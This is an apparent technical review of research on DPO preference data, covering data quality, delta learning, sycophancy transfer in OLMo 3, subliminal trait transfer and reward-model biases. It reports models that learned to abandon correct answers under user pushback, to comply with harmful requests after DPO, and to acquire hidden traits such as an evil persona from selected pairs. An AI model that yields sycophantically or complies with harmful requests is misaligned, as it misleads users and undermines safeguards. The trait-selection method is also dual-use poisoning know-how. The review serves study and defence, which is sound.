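In both series, changing one response also changes the gap in quality between the two, so a second experiment separated the effect of the gap from that of the chosen response's quality. When the average gap stayed about the same, better chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2. When the chosen responses were identical and only the gap widened, the gain was 0.8 to 1.4 points. The changes in quality and gap were not equally large, but quality still had the larger effect after adjusting for this. Each additional point of reward in the chosen response added 2.3 to 4.0 points on AlpacaEval 2, and each additional point of gap added 0.3 to 0.9.

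These are again averages of three seeds, with no published spread. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, which implies a standard error of up to about 1.6 points for a score near 30%. The effect of the chosen responses' quality is much larger than that, but the effect of the gap could be zero.

Pairs with a small gap were still useful, raising the AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.7 to 28.4 when the chosen responses were good. This supports MixDPO's argument that a small margin alone is not enough reason to discard a pair.

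### When the model writes the rejected responses

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* also gives a theoretical reason why chosen responses might dominate. Suppose that the policy being trained writes every rejected response. When β is small, all pairs have roughly the same weight in the DPO gradient, so the rejected responses contribute the average of ∇ log π(y | x) over the policy's own output. That average is zero:

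Σ π(y | x) × ∇ log π(y | x) = ∇ Σ π(y | x) = ∇ 1 = 0, where the sums are over all responses y.

To a first approximation, only the chosen responses still affect training, and this form of DPO does the same as SFT on them. The experiments fit this prediction. With training on the UltraFeedback prompts, this form of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, and SFT on the same chosen responses scored 35.8.

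The argument does not apply when another model writes the rejected responses, because their average gradient is then generally not zero. It also does not establish whether the result depends on the quality of the chosen responses or on the quality gap between chosen and rejected ones, because when the rejected responses are as good as the policy's own, raising the quality of the chosen ones widens the gap by the same amount.

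Adding some on-policy responses to existing data also helped more when the chosen responses were high-quality. With 10% on-policy data, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 for high-quality chosen responses and from 25.8 to 27.7 for low-quality ones. Increasing the share to 20% did not improve it further. In the high-quality case, the TruthfulQA score fell by about two points.

### Learning from pairs of weak responses

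Geng and colleagues show that pairs of weak responses can be useful for training, so the chosen responses don't set the limit on what a model can learn. In their simplest experiment, they measured how many bold section headings Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote when asked to include some. The untuned model wrote 5.9 on average, and the researchers then trained it on responses with fewer.

| Training | Headings per response |
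|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards the examples, while DPO moved it in the direction of the difference between the paired responses, far beyond either one. In one example, the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Someone reading the pairs could have predicted more headings, but hardly an increase from 6 to 81, since no response had more than three. The training settings, which the researchers selected on a validation set, may partly explain the size of the effect.

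They then applied the idea to general quality, with the same 8B Tülu 3 model as the student. They built the delta learning data by pairing responses from two small models of the same family on about 265,000 prompts, as the OLMo 3 team later did. This avoided the cost of labelling with GPT-4o, which was about $10,000 for the original Tülu 3 data. The next table shows the student's average on 11 benchmarks and its average on three tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

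| Preference data | Benchmark average | AlpacaEval 2 | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 57.2 | 12.2 | 90.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 15.8 | 89.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 24.9 | 82.0 |
| Tülu 3 preference data | 63.0 | 32.8 | 79.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 36.1 | 74.7 |

The 1.5B Qwen model averages 45.8 on the same benchmarks, more than 11 points below the student, yet training the student to prefer its responses over those of a worse model still improved the student. Longer answers do not explain the gains, because the chosen responses in all three weak datasets were shorter on average than the rejected ones.

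The best weak data matched the Tülu 3 data, but their 0.4-point lead is too small to show that the weak data are better. Geng and colleagues trained their best configuration with five seeds and reported the best run, and the Tülu 3 team also reported the best of several seeds. The best of five runs is expected to score about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the best run has far too small an effect to explain the 6.2-point gain over the untuned student.

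The more a dataset raised the benchmark average, the more it lowered resistance to jailbreaks. Geng and colleagues suggest that the Qwen 3B data lowered resistance the most because the 3B model is itself easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B one. This can't fully explain the drop, because Llama 3B is harder to jailbreak than Llama 1B (80.5 compared with 74.4), but choosing its responses still lowered the student's resistance by about eight points. The researchers suspect that the prompts, which all four datasets share, are partly responsible. Comparing the two teachers' scores on a test therefore doesn't reliably predict how the student's score will change. These tests also don't cover every side effect, such as the rise in sycophantic agreement in OLMo 3.

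### Why the difference between weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues analyse a simple classifier to explain these results. The student, the two teachers and the correct rule are all vectors, and a model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its vector and the correct one. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels moves it towards that teacher and away from the worse one. Let α₀, α_c and α_r be the cosines of the angles that the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher make with the correct rule. A small training step improves the student if

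(α_c − α_r) × (1 − α₀²) > α₀ × s,

where s measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own errors. In a space with many dimensions, randomly drawn errors are almost perpendicular, so s is close to zero. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, the left side is about 0.10. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers improve the student.

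The analogy's weak point is its assumption that errors are random. Language models learn from similar text, so they probably share many mistakes. Mistakes that both teachers make equally often cancel out in the difference, but the student can still learn a mistake that the better teacher makes more often.

### Whether the two results conflict

Geng and colleagues also paired seven Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in every combination to make 21 datasets of 100,000 prompts each. GPT-4o rated the quality of each model's responses from 1 to 5. The student's benchmark average rose with the gap between the two teachers' ratings until the gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off. Improving the chosen responses helped until they were about as good as the student's own, but made little difference after that.

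Two datasets lowered the average despite a positive gap between the chosen and rejected responses. The 72B model wrote the chosen responses, and the 32B or 14B model wrote the rejected ones. The probabilities of both responses fell during training, as in the cases of likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues studied. Geng and colleagues suggest that this fall is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the student's, because training then suppresses good behaviour.

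In these experiments, the researchers tried six combinations of learning rate and β for each dataset and kept the best, so not every setting was held fixed. This is a fair way to measure the best result each dataset can produce, but it probably understates how much results vary for a developer who uses one standard configuration. The comparison of five public datasets used fixed settings, which may suit some datasets better than others.

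*What Matters in Data for DPO?* appears to contradict these findings, because it reports that the quality of the chosen responses matters much more than the gap in quality between chosen and rejected responses. The two studies probably disagree because they cover different ranges and emphasise different benchmarks. The model being trained cannot explain the disagreement, since both studies started from the same Tülu 3 model.

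The two studies measured the gap on different scales. The smallest average gap in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* was 1.34 points of reward, which may be past the level where a wider gap stops helping. Its weaker chosen responses may also be worse than the student's own, and Geng and colleagues agree that quality matters in that range. Checking either possibility would require scoring the student's own responses and both sets of pairs on one scale.

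When the chosen responses are already good, the gain from improving them further depends on the benchmark. Replacing the second-best chosen responses with the best ones added 5.6 points on AlpacaEval 2, but only 0.8 points on average across the other four benchmarks. The smaller gain is close to the levelling-off that Geng and colleagues found, and AlpacaEval 2 is only one of their 11 benchmarks. Even on AlpacaEval 2, a model can score about as well without excellent chosen responses. Geng and colleagues' student model scored 36.1 with chosen responses from a 3B model, almost the same as the 36.5 that the other study achieved with the best of five responses.

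Developers therefore benefit most from improving the chosen responses when these are worse than the student's own, or when chat quality is the main goal. They benefit most from widening the gap between the chosen and rejected responses when the two are nearly equal in quality.

### The influence of single pairs

All these experiments treat quality as a property of the responses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that the value of a pair also depends on the model. Ideally, one would measure the value of a pair by training with and without it and comparing the results on a validation set, but this would take one training run per pair. They approximate it with an influence function:

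influence of a pair = (gradient of the validation loss) · (gradient of the loss on that pair).

A small training step on the pair lowers the validation loss by approximately the learning rate times the influence. A positive value therefore means that learning this pair also helps with the validation pairs, and a negative value means that it makes them worse. Both gradients depend on the current parameters, so the same pair has a different influence on different models. (The full formula also includes the curvature of the loss, which the researchers leave out because it is too expensive to compute.)

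Researchers calculated the influence of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs on two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, then divided the pairs into thirds by influence and continued training on each third separately. The third with the lowest influence increased the loss on 300 test pairs, as expected, but the middle third unexpectedly gave better results than the top third. With the top third, the average gap between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected test responses kept growing, but the test loss eventually rose.

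An invented example with two test pairs shows how the average gap and the average loss can both rise. If both gaps are 1, the average loss is 0.31. If training changes them to 6 and −1, the average gap rises to 2.5 and the average loss rises to 0.66. The first pair's loss can fall by at most 0.31, but the second pair's loss rises by 1 because the model now ranks that pair incorrectly. Zhang and colleagues attribute their result to imperfect validation labels. The pairs that match the validation set most closely may also match its errors.

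Calculating the influence of 5,000 pairs took about ten hours for the 1B model, so the researchers developed a substitute that takes five minutes. It combines a pair's implicit reward gap with the difference between the pair's loss under the current model and under a copy tuned on the validation set. They keep pairs that fall in the middle range on both measures. The table shows how often a judge preferred the tuned model's AlpacaEval responses to those of the same model before DPO.

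| Pairs used for DPO | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All 48,908 training pairs | 78.4% | 63.9% |
| Random 64% | 75.9% | 64.1% |
| Selected 64% | 87.1% | 71.5% |
| The pairs left out by the selection | 61.2% | 58.3% |
| Validation set only (12,227 pairs) | 73.3% | 67.8% |

Training on the discarded pairs gave poor results, and their smaller number doesn't explain this. Training on only the validation set, an even smaller random sample of the same data, worked much better. The table gives one figure per configuration, and small differences seem unreliable, because on Qwen a fifth of the data beat the full training set by 3.9 points. The selection's lead of 7.6 points on Qwen is therefore less certain than its lead of 8.7 on Llama, where the smaller random samples did worse than the full set.

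Zhang and colleagues conclude that a pair that benefits one model may harm another, because their method selects different pairs for different models, with more overlap between models from the same family. This shows that the scores depend on the model, but not that the pairs selected for one model would harm another. A direct test would train each model on the pairs selected for the other. A simpler filter, which keeps the pairs with the largest difference in GPT-4 scores, raised Llama's AlpacaEval win rate from 78.4% to 81.1% but left Qwen's unchanged at about 63.8%. This suggests a difference between models. The experiment with code-only data is stronger evidence of one, although it concerns a whole dataset instead of single pairs.

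A pair's influence can also change during training. For Llama-3.2-1B, the correlation between influence and the implicit reward gap fell from 0.67 at an early checkpoint to 0.06 after five passes over the data. A score computed before training may therefore be a poor guide to a pair's value later in the run.

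## Traits learned from pairs that do not show them

Preference tuning can change a behaviour that none of the training pairs display. The best-documented case is the 7B version of OLMo 3 Instruct, which became much more likely during its DPO stage to give up correct answers. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues traced this change by altering the preference data and repeating the DPO stage. They could do this because the Allen Institute publishes the preference data and the model from each stage of training.

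### How often OLMo 3 gives up a correct answer

The test uses multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The model answers a question, the user objects, and the model answers again. The objections come in 11 wordings, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." To compare the models fairly, the test uses 1,000 questions that all 49 models in the study had answered correctly, so any change of answer is from right to wrong. The sycophantic agreement rate is the percentage of answers that change, averaged over the 11 wordings.

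The rate rose from 12.5% after SFT to 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after the final stage of reinforcement learning. DPO raised it for 10 of the 11 wordings, though by very different amounts. It went from 10% to 60% with one wording and from 0.1% to 3.3% with another. It stayed at zero with the eleventh.

Blank and colleagues also tried six objections that name a particular wrong answer. The model gave in to 97.5% of these after SFT and 96.7% after DPO. They argue that this does not affect their findings, which rely on differences between models, not absolute rates. But with these objections the two models barely differ. DPO increased the tendency to drop a correct answer when the user offers no alternative, which is narrower than sycophancy in general. The questions are also unusually easy, because they are the 1,032 out of about 14,000 that all 49 models could answer.

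### The models that wrote the responses

Blank and colleagues repeated the DPO stage with only the delta learning pairs, whose teachers were Qwen3-32B (chosen) and Qwen3-0.6B (rejected), and again with only the pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged. The GPT-judged pairs gave a rate of 21.1%. The delta learning pairs, whose appeal is that they raise benchmark scores cheaply, gave 38.1%, which is more than the full dataset. (The text of the paper puts this figure at 35%, but its full results give 38.1%.)

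They then swapped the roles of the two teachers, so that the small model's responses became the chosen ones. The rate fell to 0.6%, compared with 12.5% for the SFT model. Since the prompts and the teachers were the same, the direction of the comparison must have caused the difference. Swapping also damaged the model, so it is not a remedy. Accuracy on the full MMLU test was 39.3%, compared with 57.7% for the original direction. Part of that gap comes from wordy answers that hit the length limit before naming an option.

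In the same test, Qwen3-32B gave up 13.6% of its correct answers and Qwen3-0.6B gave up 0.6%. The student that learned from their responses was therefore almost three times as likely to give in as the more sycophantic teacher. Geng and colleagues saw a similar overshoot in their experiment with section headings.

### Predicting the student from its teachers

In theory, delta learning data reward a response according to the log ratio of its probabilities under the two teachers. Blank and colleagues applied this to the act of giving in, and predicted the student's rate from

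ln(s_C / s_R),

where s_C and s_R are the sycophantic agreement rates of the chosen and rejected teachers. For the original pair this is ln(13.6 / 0.6), or about 3.1. They trained 15 more students on responses from other pairs of teachers, always from the same model family. The table shows half of the 16 combinations.

| Chosen teacher (rate) | Rejected teacher (rate) | Log ratio | Student's rate |
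|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | 2.2 | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | 0.6 | 22.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 0.5 | 17.9% |
| Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | −0.2 | 24.5% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | −0.6 | 5.1% |
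| Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | −3.1 | 0.6% |

The log ratio explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates (R² = 0.76). The chosen teacher's own rate predicts them poorly by comparison. Llama 3.1 8B gives in to 44.9% of objections and Qwen3 14B to only 5.3%, yet the student with Qwen3 14B as its chosen teacher ended up with the higher rate, because its rejected teacher hardly ever gives in. The GPT-judged pairs also fit the pattern when the researchers averaged the rates of the models that wrote chosen or rejected responses, weighted by the number of pairs.

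Much of this correlation comes from one teacher, Qwen3 0.6B. The six of the 16 combinations that include it have the six most extreme log ratios. Among the other ten, where the teachers' rates differ by a factor of less than three, the log ratio explains only about 18% of the variation. The slope is nearly the same with or without Qwen3 0.6B, about six percentage points per unit of log ratio, so the relationship may well hold for similar teachers. But predictions from the fitted line typically miss by about six points, which is as large as the effect of most differences between teachers.

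Larger models in these families are often more sycophantic, so a high log ratio usually means that the chosen teacher is also more capable. Qwen3 14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3 4B, but choosing its responses over the 4B model's doubled the student's rate of sycophancy, and the opposite choice lowered it to 6.6%. This suggests that capability, or something related to it, matters as well. The OLMo 2 pair is evidence that the teachers' sycophancy itself matters, because the smaller model is more sycophantic and choosing its responses gave the higher rate. Testing teachers that are equally capable but differ in sycophancy would separate the two explanations.

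The theory also has a gap, because the reward formula covers only the prompts in the dataset, where users almost never object. Applying it to conversations where users do object assumes that the student generalises to them in proportion to the teachers' rates. The experiments roughly support this assumption, but the derivation does not guarantee it.

### The same prompts with other responses, and other training methods

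Blank and colleagues used Tülu 3 to separate the effect of the responses from that of the prompts. DPO on the original Tülu 3 pairs lowered the 8B model's rate from 11.4% after SFT to 7.0%. When they kept the prompts but took the chosen responses from Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B, the rate rose to 27.0%. Tuning the same SFT model on the OLMo 3 preference data gave a rate of 28.6%. A developer therefore could not have predicted from the prompts alone whether the rate would rise or fall.

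Here too, the result depends on the kind of objection. The delta learning pairs made the Tülu 3 model more likely to yield to a vague objection but less likely to yield when the user named a wrong answer. In the second case, the model gave in 71% of the time after SFT and about 60% of the time after tuning on any of the three datasets.

The increase also occurs with methods other than DPO. The researchers trained OLMo 3 on the same data with six other methods that contrast chosen and rejected responses. Four of them (KTO, APO-Zero, SimPO and ORPO) gave rates between 32% and 44%, with mostly readable answers. IPO gave 42%, but 27% of its second answers named no option. APO-Down gave 44.5%, but this means little because nearly half of its second answers named no option. SFT on the chosen responses alone raised the rate to 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Most of the effect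 therefore came from the contrast with the rejected responses, which SFT does not use.

### What someone reading the pairs would find

The preference data contain almost no conversations like those in the test. Only 4% of the pairs have more than one turn. Blank and colleagues searched these for users correcting the model and found 11 pairs, out of about 260,000, where the correction concerned a fact. In those 11, the user usually asks the model to add or update information it missed. Both responses comply, and the chosen one is simply better written or more complete.

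The pairs might still have taught a general habit of agreeing. To check, the researchers had an AI judge rate how strongly each response endorsed the user's position, without telling it which response was chosen. It found agreement in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one response in a pair endorsed a belief, that response was chosen 10.6% of the time if the belief was false and 87.3% of the time if it was true. Someone reading these pairs would have expected training to make the model better at resisting mistaken users.

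### An unwanted effect that filtering reduced

A developer who discovers an unwanted trait after training could look for the responsible pairs, remove them and train again. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) had some success with this approach on OLMo 2 7B, the predecessor of OLMo 3. DPO had made the model comply with harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction. When asked to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, the model refused every time, both before and after DPO. When the request included a 50-word limit, it still refused before DPO but complied in 95% of attempts afterwards.

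Their method looks for pairs that push the model's internal states in the same direction as the unwanted behaviour:

1. For each of 150 harmful requests, they ran the refusal from before DPO and the harmful response from after DPO through the SFT model. They averaged the internal states over each response and subtracted one average from the other.
2. They averaged the 150 differences to get a single direction, called a probe.
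3. For every preference pair, they computed the same kind of difference between the chosen and rejected responses.
4. They ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the probe.

Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked of the 378,000 pairs and retraining cut harmful responses by 63%. Swapping the labels of those pairs instead cut harmful responses by 78%, with a small loss in mathematics. Twenty models had written the responses in this dataset, and removing every pair with a response from any of four of them cut harmful responses by 84%. That figure is not directly comparable with the others, because dropping four models would remove about 37% of the pairs instead of 8% if the 20 models contributed equally, and because the researchers tried several groups of four and reported the most effective.

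Many of the responsible pairs are easy to recognise. In the highest-ranked pairs, the request is explicit or demeaning, the chosen response complies, and the rejected one refuses. An AI judge that rated the toxicity of the responses also ranked the pairs usefully, although filtering by the probe worked better once the researchers removed 30,000 pairs. The probe needs the tuned model, so in this form it can't predict an effect before tuning.

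### Why filtering failed for sycophantic agreement

Blank and colleagues applied the same method to OLMo 3, but removing up to 60,000 pairs did not reduce the rate of sycophantic agreement. The rates after training on random subsets of the delta learning pairs help explain why.

| Delta learning pairs | Sycophantic agreement |
|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
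| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |
| All, about 125,000 | 38.1% |

About 75,000 pairs matched the effect of the full dataset, which is more than three times as large. Even if all 60,000 removed pairs had been delta learning pairs, about 65,000 of those would have remained, along with the GPT-judged ones. Judging by the table, 65,000 randomly chosen pairs would give a rate of around 30%. Removing 60,000 pairs could only have worked if a small group of pairs caused most of the effect and the method found them.

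The researchers conclude that the effect is spread across the whole dataset. The table alone does not prove this, because a random 60% of the pairs would also contain about 60% of any small harmful group. Their main evidence is that two ranking methods (the second appears below) failed to find such a group, but a better method could still find one. Each run made a single pass over its data, so runs with more pairs also trained for more steps. This may explain some of the difference between 10,000 and 75,000 pairs.

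Other evidence also suggests that such methods often fail outside the cases for which they were developed. The choice of a probe is probably not the cause, since *Concept Influence* found that attribution with probes performs about as well as much slower methods. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* tested several methods on supervised fine-tuning of OLMo 3, and for most behaviours none of them did better than removing examples at random. For example, fewer than 0.2% of the training examples contained "valid" together with "feeling" or "concern", but removing the 10% of examples that the methods ranked highest did not make the model any less likely to write "Your feelings are valid". The methods did work when the researchers had mixed harmful examples into benign data themselves.

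A single dataset can produce both traits that appear in individual pairs and traits that do not. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that the OLMo 3 preference data also weakened models' refusals of certain harmful requests. According to the Allen Institute (Ai2), researchers linked that change to individual pairs. An audit that explains one side effect of a dataset may therefore miss others.

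### Hidden signals in ordinary pairs

Researchers had already produced traits from unrelated data on purpose. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a student model on number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for owls, and the student developed the same preference. They call this effect subliminal learning. The teacher in such experiments often gets its trait from a system prompt, an instruction given before the conversation begins.

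Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, showed that ordinary preference data can have similar effects without any specially written responses. Their method, logit-linear selection, gives each existing pair a score for a trait that a system prompt s describes:

score = [log P(chosen | x, s) − log P(rejected | x, s)] − [log P(chosen | x) − log P(rejected | x)].

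The first bracket is the model's preference for the chosen response with the system prompt, and the second is its preference without it. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses have log probabilities of −43.0 and −44.3 with the system prompt, and −40.0 and −41.0 without it. The first bracket is then 1.3 and the second is 1.0, so the score is 0.3. The text of the pair may have nothing to do with the trait.

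DPO on the highest-scoring pairs made student models behave as if they had received the system prompt. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026) describes three kinds of test. Models became fond of an animal even though all pairs that mentioned it had been removed, answered in a foreign language after training only on English pairs, and took on the persona of an evil ruler. In one test, a tuned model asked about personal budgeting warned of "the elephant in the bushes", meaning a large unexpected bill.

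These experiments show how much someone inspecting the pairs can miss, but not how often this happens by accident, since the researchers chose the pairs for their effect. The OLMo 3 case is better evidence on that point because nobody selected its pairs to make the model give in.

### How weak correlations add up

The explanation for these results relies on a regularity in language models' probabilities. Imagine a table with a row for every possible system prompt and a column for every combination of a prompt and a response, where each cell holds the log probability of that response. The table is unimaginably large. But if it has low rank, a short list of numbers for each row and each column is enough to reconstruct it approximately:

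log P(r | p, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r).

Here φ(s) is the list for the system prompt, ψ(p, r) is the list for the prompt and response, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found this structure in a wide range of models. They could generate a response to one prompt by combining a model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts. Syla and Li (2026), in *Lecture 20*, say that the lists have about 10,000 entries and that untrained networks lack the structure, which emerges during pretraining.

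Under this approximation, each system prompt s has a direction, φ(s) minus φ for an empty system prompt. Each preference pair also has a direction, ψ for the chosen response minus ψ for the rejected one. The score is the dot product of the two directions, so it measures how far the pair points towards the trait.

A simplified calculation shows how pairs that barely point towards a trait can produce it together. Suppose that each pair's direction is a random vector of length 1 in 10,000 dimensions. Its component along the trait then has a typical size of 1/√10,000, or 0.01, and is as likely to be negative as positive. Among the pairs where it is positive, the average is about 0.008. With n such pairs, these components add up to 0.008n. The components in all other directions mostly cancel, and their combined length grows only as √n. The cosine of the angle between the sum and the trait is therefore

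0.008n / √((0.008n)² + n).

A cosine of 1 would mean that the sum points exactly towards the trait.

| Number of pairs | Pairs with a positive component | Random pairs (typical size) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 0.93 | 0.01 |

Half of all random pairs have a positive component in the direction of the trait, so no single pair here is unusual. Someone reading the pairs one at a time would not see the trait, even though the sum of the pairs points almost entirely towards it.

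The same arithmetic fits the OLMo 3 case without any selection of pairs. If the stronger teacher's responses lean very slightly more towards a trait than the weaker teacher's, the delta learning pairs have a positive average component in the trait's direction. If we assume an average of 0.008, the sum of 125,000 pairs has a cosine of 0.94 with the trait, and removing 60,000 pairs at random lowers it only to 0.90. Any small, consistent lean has the same effect given enough pairs.

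In real training, pairs do not point in random directions, since many of them share features such as length and formatting. DPO also gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly. The account further assumes that training changes φ and leaves ψ almost fixed, which Syla and Li describe as a working hypothesis. Shetty's theorem, which relies on similar assumptions, guarantees that the changes in the tuned model's preferences correlate with those that the system prompt would cause, but not that they match. The effects of different examples are also not always additive. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found, mostly in supervised fine-tuning of small models, that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of bad data.

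### Transfer between model families

In the original experiments on subliminal learning, the trait passed to the student only if the student and teacher shared a base model. Stanford's *Subliminal Effects* (2026) gives the example of data from GPT-4.1 nano, which affected a student based on the same model but not one based on Qwen2.5. This requirement would limit the problem in preference data, where the responses usually come from models other than the one being trained.

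Logit-linear selection does not have this limitation. Aden-Ali and colleagues scored pairs with one model, and the selected pairs also affected students from other families. They attribute this to different models having roughly the same ψ, so that a pair points in a similar direction for all of them. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 1B OLMo 2 model as the scorer. They tuned five students, four of them unrelated to the scorer, on pairs selected for sycophancy or misalignment. The tuned students showed more of the targeted trait than both the untuned models and models trained on randomly chosen pairs.

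Whether a trait passes between model families probably depends on the kind of text. Number sequences cover a tiny part of what a model can write, while preference data cover a wide range of subjects. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that normal-looking text can pass a positive attitude towards New York City or Ronald Reagan from one model family to another. In OLMo 3, the trait also passed from Qwen models to a student from another family.

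Whether a student picks up a trait also depends on how it is trained. Hu and colleagues could often recover the teacher's trait from number sequences that had no visible effect on the student. Two changes to the training procedure then brought out the trait in Llama models that had shown almost no sign of it. A dataset that is harmless in one training run may therefore still affect the same model under different settings.

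### Why selection made no difference in delta learning data

The score, which is meant to identify pairs that promote a trait, did not help Blank and colleagues locate the source of sycophantic agreement in OLMo 3. They compared the 25,000 delta learning pairs with the highest scores against 25,000 random ones. With OLMo 3's training settings, both sets produced the same rate of sycophantic agreement. With the settings that Aden-Ali and colleagues had used, the high-scoring pairs raised the rate by less than three points more than the random pairs did. Removing the high-scoring pairs from the dataset did not help either. The method did work as expected on Tülu 2.5, an older preference dataset whose pairs do not come from a fixed strong and weak teacher.

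The researchers attribute the failure to the way delta learning spreads the signal over every pair. This explains why random pairs have such a large effect, but not fully why high-scoring pairs do no better, since they should still point further towards the trait than the average pair. Delta learning pairs may differ too little in this respect for selection to matter.

The system prompt can also describe a somewhat different trait from the one the pairs teach. The researchers tried 12 prompts before settling on one that tells the model to yield to social pressure, which raised the rate from 22.6% to 38.6% on a separate set of questions. A prompt that called the model extremely sycophantic and told it always to agree raised the rate by only 0.8 points. An auditor who scored the data with that more obvious prompt would have measured something other than the behaviour that changed.

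Blank and colleagues recommend using teachers with similar rates of sycophantic agreement, or letting a judge choose responses from a large pool of models. Testing two teachers takes far less compute than a training run and does not require finding the responsible pairs. But developers would have to repeat the comparison for every trait they care about, and a trait nobody thought to test could still pass to the student.

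## Evidence from reward models and assistants in use

The Allen Institute publishes its preference data, but most companies with widely used assistants keep theirs private. Outsiders have to rely on audits of open reward models and on the companies' own accounts of what went wrong.

### Surface features that reward models favour

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured how five surface features (length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness) affect a reward model's choices. Ordinary responses differ in several of these at once, so the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add more of one feature, then rewrite the result to remove that feature. They compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so that both would have any side effects of rewriting, such as smoother wording.

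Three people judged each of 100 pairs of responses per feature, and four open reward models, all trained on a public dataset called Skywork, scored the same pairs. On average, the reward models' rankings differed from the human majority's choice on 39.4% of pairs. The models scored the longer response higher 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. They scored the response with more jargon higher 47.5% of the time, while people chose it 20.9% of the time. On the jargon pairs, the models' rankings differed from people's choices more than half the time. Rankings unrelated to the human choices would have differed on about 49% of those pairs, so the models' scores were no better than chance at predicting which response people would choose.

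A strong preference for a feature is not always an error. The reward models chose the response with list formatting 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists about as much, and the models and people disagreed least on this feature. For sycophancy, the reward models chose the more agreeable response less often than people did. Three commercial models that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. This matters because developers often use such models to label preference data. *One Bias After Another* (2026), which measured agreement with a user's suggested answer, found significant sycophancy in all five reward models it tested, though much less in the four newer ones.

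The human benchmark is weak for length and sycophancy, where an average of 71.9% and 74.1% of raters sided with the majority. If three raters chose between two responses at random, the average would be 75%, because they would be unanimous a quarter of the time and otherwise split two to one. The chance level here is slightly lower because raters could also call a tie. People's overall preference for shorter responses is too strong to be chance, but their judgments of single pairs are close to random. Agreement was much higher for vagueness, at 85.7%, but the three raters were the researchers themselves.

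### Tracing the biases to the training pairs

To find the source of these preferences, the researchers examined 2,500 of the Skywork pairs. When only one response in a pair had list formatting, raters had chosen that response 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. A reward model could have learned both preferences from these labels and then exaggerated them.

This explanation does not work for length. The correlation between length and the labels was about the same in the training data as in the new human judgments, which favoured shorter responses. The labels therefore do not obviously explain why the reward models scored longer responses higher. Similarly, Eisenstein and colleagues found that lists became common after RLHF although the labels showed no overall preference for them.

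To correct the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues then took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, and fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 examples per feature. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

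| Feature | Change in how often the models chose it | Change in disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| List formatting | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

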